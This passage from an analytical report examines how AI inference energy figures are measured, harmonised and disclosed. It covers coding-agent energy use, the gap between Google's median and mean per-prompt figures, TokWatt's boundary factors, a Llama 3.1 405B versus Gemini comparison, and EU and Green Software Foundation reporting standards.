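Coding agents already make many model calls that users don't see. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that they used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per typed prompt. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, they would have used 0.27 kWh.

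Hausfather's token counts come from complete logs, but he had to infer the energy. About 96% of the tokens were earlier text that the agent reread from its cache at each step, and he assumes that a cached token takes a tenth as much energy as a new one. His results range from 70 to 330 kWh, depending on the method and assumptions. He describes himself as a much heavier user than most.

Agent calls use more energy than chat requests, even with a cache. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) applies a formula for energy use to a typical coding-agent request with 68,000 tokens of context, about 63,000 of them cached. With a small Llama model, the request uses about 4.8 times as much energy as a chat request, and would use 13 times as much without the cache. Hausfather's calls averaged roughly 230,000 tokens, which helps explain why his figure per prompt is so high.

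Even a very small share of prompts like Hausfather's would make a service's median a poor guide to its total energy use. If one prompt in 600 used 150 Wh and the rest used 0.24 Wh, the mean would be 0.49 Wh, twice the median.

### Falling medians and rising demand

The median best shows how much energy an ordinary prompt uses. A university estimating its electricity use from AI needs the mean for its own mix of tasks and the number of model calls, including calls that software makes automatically. The load on a power grid depends on the total, which can't be calculated from a per-query figure without the number of queries.

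Google's median can therefore fall while its electricity use rises, so the 33-fold fall is compatible with the 37% growth in electricity demand that Brandt reports for 2025. Demand grew by 27% in 2024, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

Suppose the three-model chatbot grows from 100 million to 150 million prompts a day and sends more of them to its smallest model, so that A serves 55%, B 20% and C 25%. No model becomes more efficient, but the middle prompt now goes to A, so the published median falls from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh. The mean falls only from 0.51 to 0.48 Wh, and total consumption rises by 40%, from 51 to 72 MWh a day. Google acknowledges in a footnote that its median can change as it adds models and users change their behaviour.

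Efficiency gains don't guarantee lower total energy use. Oviedo and colleagues warn that greater efficiency can encourage people to send more queries and developers to build services that use more tokens. In Garland and Heneghan's 2030 scenario, the university would still use 36 MWh a year after an eightfold gain in efficiency, about twice as much as now.

Google's 37% growth also covers far more than Gemini. A comparison by Oviedo and colleagues implies that a company of Google's size uses roughly 22 TWh a year. A billion Gemini prompts a day at the median of 0.24 Wh would use 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.4% of that. Even if the mean were ten times the median, the share would be only about 4%. If Gemini handles anywhere near that many prompts, most of the growth must have come from other work, such as training, Search and services for cloud customers.

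## How to compare and report figures measured in different ways

Before comparing two energy figures, an analyst has to account for differences in the equipment they cover. Adjusting the figures to a common measurement boundary, known as harmonisation, usually means multiplying the narrower figure by a factor for the missing equipment. This works reasonably well for the host and the cooling, but there is no equally simple factor for how busy the machines were.

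### How TokWatt fills in missing equipment

TokWatt, the October 2026 database of 134 estimates from 13 sources, is the most systematic attempt so far to make such estimates comparable. Bahi records whether each source counts each of the five boundary components, marking the answer as yes, approximate, partial, no or unknown. The target boundary includes accelerators, host and facility overhead, but not idle machines or hardware manufacture.

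The flags decide which factor applies to each of the 132 estimates that have an energy value:

| What the estimate counts | Factor | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators but not the host | 1.72 | 3 |
| The host but not facility overhead | 1.13 | 19 |
| The whole target boundary or more, a doubled GPU figure, or an unknown boundary | 1 | 110 |

The 1.72 is Google's ratio of total energy to accelerator energy. The 1.13 is the median of four PUE values: 1.09 for Google, 1.12 for Microsoft Azure, 1.14 for Amazon and 1.27 for DeepSeek. For example, multiplying De Vries's 2.9 Wh for ChatGPT by 1.13 gives 3.3 Wh.

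Five estimates, including Altman's 0.34 Wh, have no stated measurement boundary. They get a correction factor of 1 because nobody outside the company knows what to correct. If Altman's figure covered only accelerators, the right factor would be 1.72, which would raise the estimate to 0.58 Wh.

Bahi tested how much these choices matter by recalculating seven of the database's reference values with other factors. The value for a short chat answer, 0.34 Wh, didn't change even without any harmonisation, and the largest change for any task was 12%. The values could be this stable even if the factors were wrong, because most estimates in the database need no adjustment and a median often doesn't change when a few values around it do. When someone converts a single GPU measurement, any error in the factor directly affects the result.

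### Doubling, 1.72 or 1.57

An older rule is to double the measured GPU energy, as *MIT Technology Review* did with ML.ENERGY's results. Six of TokWatt's estimates rely on this rule.

Doubling the accelerators' energy to estimate the total overstates Google's energy use, but it could be about right or too low for a company with less efficient buildings. Gemini's machines use 0.22 Wh per prompt before facility overhead, of which the accelerators use 0.14 Wh. With Google's PUE of 1.09, the total is 1.7 times the accelerators' energy. With the same machines, it would be 2.0 times at a PUE of 1.27 and 2.4 times at the industry average of 1.54.

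A different problem with the 1.72 ratio is that it includes idle machines, which TokWatt's target boundary excludes. Removing their 0.02 Wh leaves 0.22 Wh for the accelerators, host and overhead, and 0.22 ÷ 0.14 = 1.57. This is almost the same as the 1.56 implied by AI Energy Score's suggested allowances for the host and building.

Using 1.57 would lower the three affected estimates by 9%. Google's 0.24 Wh should also drop to 0.22 Wh, because that figure includes idle machines and TokWatt leaves it unadjusted. The five closely comparable chatbot figures would then range from 0.22 to 0.42 Wh, with the highest 1.9 times the lowest instead of 1.8 times.

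These are small corrections. Adjusting a database's estimates to include idle capacity would be much harder, because only one of the 132 estimates fully counts it. Every other estimate would need a factor based on Google's fleet.

### What the test on Google's two figures can show

Bahi checked the method on Google's pair of figures. Multiplying the narrow one by the boundary factor gives 0.10 × 1.72 = 0.17 Wh, only 0.72 times the fleet-wide 0.24 Wh. Bahi expected a gap, because Google took the 0.10 Wh from its most efficient data centres and a boundary factor can't correct for utilisation. (Nor can it correct for newer chips or shorter prompts.)

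The test cannot show whether 1.72 is the right factor, because that number comes from the same Google data. Multiplying the fleet's 0.14 Wh by it has to give 0.24 Wh. The test measures only the ratio of 0.10 to 0.14, which would be the same for any other boundary. With the factor of 1.57, for example, it compares 0.16 with 0.22 Wh, and the ratio is still about 0.7.

Properly testing the 1.72 multiplier would require multiplying another company's accelerator measurement by it and comparing the result with that company's fleet-wide figure. No other company has yet published both numbers.

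### Converting between chips and number formats

Oviedo and colleagues go further than TokWatt by converting measurements to a common chip and number format. They divide the energy used by a 16-bit model by 1.7 to estimate what an 8-bit version would use. They multiply energy measured on Nvidia's newer B200 by 2.8 to estimate the energy on an H100, which converts ML.ENERGY's 3.32 Wh for a long answer from DeepSeek-V3 on the B200 to 9.30 Wh.

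Both factors are ratios of speed, not of energy. A B200 draws more power than an H100, so its advantage in energy should be smaller than its advantage in speed. Oviedo and colleagues quote a SemiAnalysis estimate that the newer generation does 47–82% more arithmetic per watt. At that range, the DeepSeek answer would take 4.9 to 6.0 Wh on an H100. Arithmetic per watt is also an imperfect guide, because generating text depends heavily on memory speed, but the difference between this range and 9.30 Wh shows how uncertain the 9.30 Wh figure is.

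The conversion between number formats also depends on the load, because 8-bit models usually save energy only in large batches. Dividing by 1.7 may be reasonable for a full server, but for AI Energy Score's test, which runs one request at a time, it could even adjust the figure in the wrong direction. Anyone who converts a figure this way should report the original measurement beside it.

### What a figure should state

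*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate AI models by the electricity they turn into tokens. It calls for benchmarks to report joules per token, power adjusted for PUE, and output adjusted for utilisation. It also calls for them to disclose the workload, batching, hardware and measurement boundary, and to state the answer quality and response time at which the figures apply.

That is a good list for benchmarks. Comparisons that involve production fleets also need to cover how the analyst chose the sites and averaged the results:

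| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Unit of work, with prompt and answer tokens | A one-token classification and a 4,000-token conversation can both count as one request. |
| Measurement boundary | The same Gemini prompt uses 0.14 Wh if only accelerators count and 0.24 Wh if the rest of the fleet's equipment does. |
| Batch size or number of simultaneous requests, and the response-time limit | Larger batches cut energy per token several-fold, and the response-time limit decides how large they can be. |
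| Utilisation and its definition | A chip can be busy nearly 100% of the time while using less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. |
| Sites sampled, and the rule for choosing them | Choosing sites for their low energy use guarantees a low result. |
| Median or mean | Only the mean gives the total when multiplied by the number of queries. |
| Hardware and number format | Newer chips and smaller number formats can change the energy of the same answer. |
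| Model | A smaller model may use less energy but give a worse answer. |
| Date of the measurement | Google reported a 33-fold fall for its median prompt in one year. |

The example in the first row comes from *Amortizing AI training carbon footprint*, which estimates that one of those two requests takes about ten times as much computing as the other.

If an author can add only two details to a figure in watt-hours, they should be the token counts and the measurement boundary. Without them, a reader can't tell whether two figures describe similar work on similar equipment. The next most important detail is the batch size for a benchmark, or the averaging method for a fleet-wide estimate.

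### Llama 3.1 405B beside Gemini

Oviedo and colleagues quote ML.ENERGY's figure of 0.21 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 405B. The model ran on H100s with 8-bit weights, and its answers averaged 367 tokens. Google's figure for Gemini is 0.24 Wh, so the open Llama model seems to use about an eighth less energy.

That impression comes from the boundary. ML.ENERGY counts only GPUs, so the matching Gemini figure is the 0.14 Wh for active accelerators across the fleet. On this basis Llama uses 1.5 times as much as Gemini. The comparison needs no multiplier, because Google published its breakdown. (The true ratio may be a little higher, because Google's tray readings probably cover slightly more than the chips.)

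The Llama figure can also be scaled up to a whole server and building by multiplying it by 1.57, which gives 0.33 Wh. Dividing it instead by the GPU share of 50–70% that Chung and colleagues cite gives 0.30 to 0.42 Wh.

The next adjustment is for load, because ML.ENERGY keeps its batches full while Google's fleet has quiet hours and spare machines. Microsoft's allowances for these, 1.08 and 1.10, raise the 0.33 Wh to 0.39 Wh. Microsoft's whole fleet factor could plausibly range from 1.2 to 1.7. Dividing out the 10% for networks, which Google excludes, leaves 1.09 to 1.55. Multiplying the low end of this range by the low end of the energy estimate's range, and then doing the same with the high ends, gives 0.33 to 0.65 Wh.

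| What is counted | Llama 3.1 405B | Median Gemini prompt |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.21 Wh | 0.24 Wh |
| Accelerators only | 0.21 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Accelerators, host and building | 0.33 Wh (0.30–0.42) | 0.22 Wh |
| The same plus an allowance for quiet hours and spare machines | 0.39 Wh (0.33–0.65) | 0.24 Wh |

The Gemini column reflects real traffic in every row, while the Llama column does so only in the last. That row is therefore the fairest comparison, but it also relies most on assumptions. A company that spread light traffic over many machines could use more than 0.65 Wh per query.

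Nobody outside Google can adjust for answer length, because Google hasn't published the typical length of Gemini's answers. If Llama's energy use is proportional to the length of its answer, its central estimate of 0.39 Wh falls to Gemini's 0.24 Wh at about 225 tokens. Across the full range of estimates, this break-even length is between 135 and 265 tokens. Gemini uses less energy for the same amount of text if its typical answer is longer than the break-even length, but Llama might use less if Gemini's typical answer is shorter.

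Both medians are based on averages. ML.ENERGY's is presumably the middle result of several test settings, and Google's is the average for its middle model. Dividing one of them by a mean-to-median conversion factor would therefore probably add an error.

There is also no good factor to correct for the differences in model, chips and date. Someone comparing the two products would want to keep those differences anyway, since a better model and better chips really do lower energy use. The result to report is that a 367-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B would probably use 0.33 to 0.65 Wh in a large fleet, while the median Gemini text prompt, of unknown length, used 0.24 Wh in May 2025.

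### A model disclosure

Google could have presented its figures as follows, using only numbers that it did publish:

In May 2025, the median text prompt to Gemini Apps used 0.24 Wh across the whole fleet. This figure includes active accelerators, their hosts, idle machines reserved for Gemini's models, and data centre overhead, but not training, networks or users' devices. "Median" here means the average for the model that served the middle prompt, with models ranked by their average energy per prompt. Active accelerators alone used 0.14 Wh across the fleet, and 0.10 Wh in the 10% of data centres with the lowest daily energy per prompt. The 0.24 Wh figure is 2.4 times the 0.10 Wh figure. Hosts account for a factor of 1.4, idle machines 1.1, data centre overhead 1.1, and the choice of data centres 1.4. The 0.10 Wh figure understates the fleet's accelerator energy because Google selected those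 data centres for their low energy use, and it could be above or below the result of a fully loaded benchmark. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts will probably underestimate total energy, because some prompts use far more than the median.

Separate factors help readers adjust other measurements. A reader who knew only the combined factor of 2.4 might multiply ML.ENERGY's 0.21 Wh by it and get 0.50 Wh. That would assume the gap between ML.ENERGY's test and a real fleet equals the gap between Google's best sites and its average, and there is no evidence that it does. With separate factors, the reader can apply the first three and treat the fourth as unknown.

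A complete disclosure would add the token counts, the mean, the types of chip, the batch sizes, the share of prompts that the selected sites served, and a defined measure of utilisation. Elsworth and colleagues presumably had access to most of these, so adding them would take little extra work. It is less clear whether a company would be willing to publish them.

### Narrow or fleet-wide

The main advantage of a narrow figure is that other people can check it. Anyone with the same GPUs can repeat an ML.ENERGY test, change only the model and attribute any difference in energy use to that change. Google's fleet figure would change if Gemini gained users, gave longer answers or moved to new chips, even if the model stayed the same.

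A fleet-wide figure is better for measuring consumption and showing savings. If Google halved the energy used by Gemini's idle machines, the fleet-wide figure of 0.24 Wh would fall by about 0.01 Wh, while the benchmark-style figure of 0.10 Wh wouldn't change. At a billion prompts a day, Google would save roughly 10 megawatt-hours daily.

Fleet-wide figures can also create bad incentives. A company could lower its energy per prompt by adding a feature that sends huge numbers of tiny prompts, even though its total consumption would rise. Publishing the total as well would show the increase.

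Outsiders can benchmark an open model themselves, so a company adds more by publishing its fleet-wide figure. If the model is closed, only the company can produce either figure. Ideally, it would run the model through a public benchmark and publish the result alongside its fleet-wide measurement. If it will publish only one, the fleet-wide figure seems the better choice because it measures electricity the company actually used.

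### The confidentiality objection

Oviedo and colleagues, who work for one of the largest operators, write that confidentiality limits what companies disclose, typically to a single representative or average query. The concern is reasonable, because a competitor who knew a company's utilisation and fleet size could estimate its traffic and spare capacity. Adding the price of the chips would give a rough cost per query, which large customers could use to negotiate prices.

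A company can show how utilisation affects energy per query without revealing its traffic. It could publish the ratio of energy per query at the fleet's real load to energy per query for the same model, chips and prompts with full batches. This ratio doesn't include the number of machines or queries.

Publishing the ratio does reveal something about average load. With Microsoft's figures for server power, the load formula gives a load of 50% for a ratio of 1.24. A company worried about this could instead publish a range, such as 1.1 to 1.3, which corresponds to loads from about 44% to 71%. That is too vague to be of much use to a competitor, but everyone else could see that a full-batch test understates the fleet's energy moderately rather than by a factor of three.

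Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold some details, but it doesn't justify publishing an energy figure with no information about load. Google has already published the share of Gemini's energy that idle machines use, and DeepSeek has published its average and peak number of servers along with their output. To protect sensitive details, companies could delay publication by a year or let an auditor check the exact values.

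### What standards and rules require

The main standards for measuring AI's energy use and the EU's rules for AI models don't appear to require operators to publish their machines' utilisation. Some of these standards and rules include the energy used by idle capacity in the total, so low utilisation raises the figure, but readers can't tell that it is the cause.

MLPerf Power is an industry benchmark that measures the electricity a machine uses while performing a standard task. According to Niu and colleagues, it relies on expensive, precise meters, usually tests a single server, and treats language models like any other AI task. They describe its purpose as comparing the efficiency of hardware. Such a test has no production traffic, so even a perfectly accurate result couldn't show how busy a fleet is.

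The Green Software Foundation, an industry group whose members include Google and Microsoft, has a broader standard called Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) for AI. It extends ISO/IEC 21031:2024, an international standard for software emissions. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives the formula:

score = (E × I + M) ÷ R

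E is the energy used, including that of all hardware reserved for the software. I is the carbon intensity of the local grid, M is a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R is the number of units of work. For language models in use, the unit is a token.

This standard is close to Google's fleet-wide method because it counts reserved hardware, and companies would have to count tokens to use its unit. But the score is in grams of carbon dioxide, so it depends on the local electricity supply as well as energy use. In the foundation's example, 1,000 megawatt-hours cause about 20 tonnes of emissions in Sweden and 700 in Poland. A company could therefore cut the operational part of its score 35-fold by moving its servers from Poland to Sweden, without saving any electricity. Comparing energy use requires companies to publish the energy figure, E, separately.

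The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* calls for AI providers to disclose two scores, one for developing a model and one for using it. The standard is voluntary, and nobody has to verify the scores. The foundation planned to submit the standard to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to the timeline in its *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*.

The Green Software Foundation's newer project, *Measure the Energy Efficiency of Your Software*, may suit energy comparisons better. It describes a score in kilowatt-hours per unit of work, with no carbon in the formula. Its boundary includes accelerators, hosts, idle reserve machines, facility overhead and networking equipment, which makes it slightly broader than Google's. Utilisation is only one possible input for people who calculate energy instead of measuring it. The specification is still a pre-draft.

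Customers of AI services would have trouble applying any of these standards by themselves. The Green Software Foundation describes an organisation that knew how much data its software moved but couldn't measure the energy used because someone else owned the hardware. The carbon reports that large cloud companies give their customers don't show energy per AI request, so they don't help much.

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". The requirement took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Green Software Foundation points out that the law sets no method or unit of work, and that only the authorities see the documents. A developer could therefore comply without publishing anything about its energy use per query.

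The accompanying code of practice includes a form for reporting the energy used in training and, where applicable, in answering queries. Developers can omit energy data if they lack critical information from their computing or hardware supplier. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman that this exemption violates the Act.

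A common method may take some time to develop. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that the Commission had lowered the priority of the method for estimating energy consumption. The Commission has nevertheless paid for a study of how to measure AI's energy use, and the Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a consultation that will inform the study. One possible result is an energy and emissions label for AI. For the label to show how a product performs in service, its designers will have to decide whether to count idle machines and which load to test.

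EU member states must already make data centres publish information on their energy performance, according to a draft regulation from the European Commission (2026). The Commission's final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), followed in September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the scheme would cover sites with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, and the first labels should appear in 2027. The Commission is also consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

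These labels could improve the facility part of an estimate, because analysts could use figures for an actual building instead of an assumed PUE. They would be much less useful for assessing a chatbot, which can run in many data centres and share each one with other services. A building's rating therefore can't show how much energy a query uses or how many of the machines reserved for the chatbot are idle.
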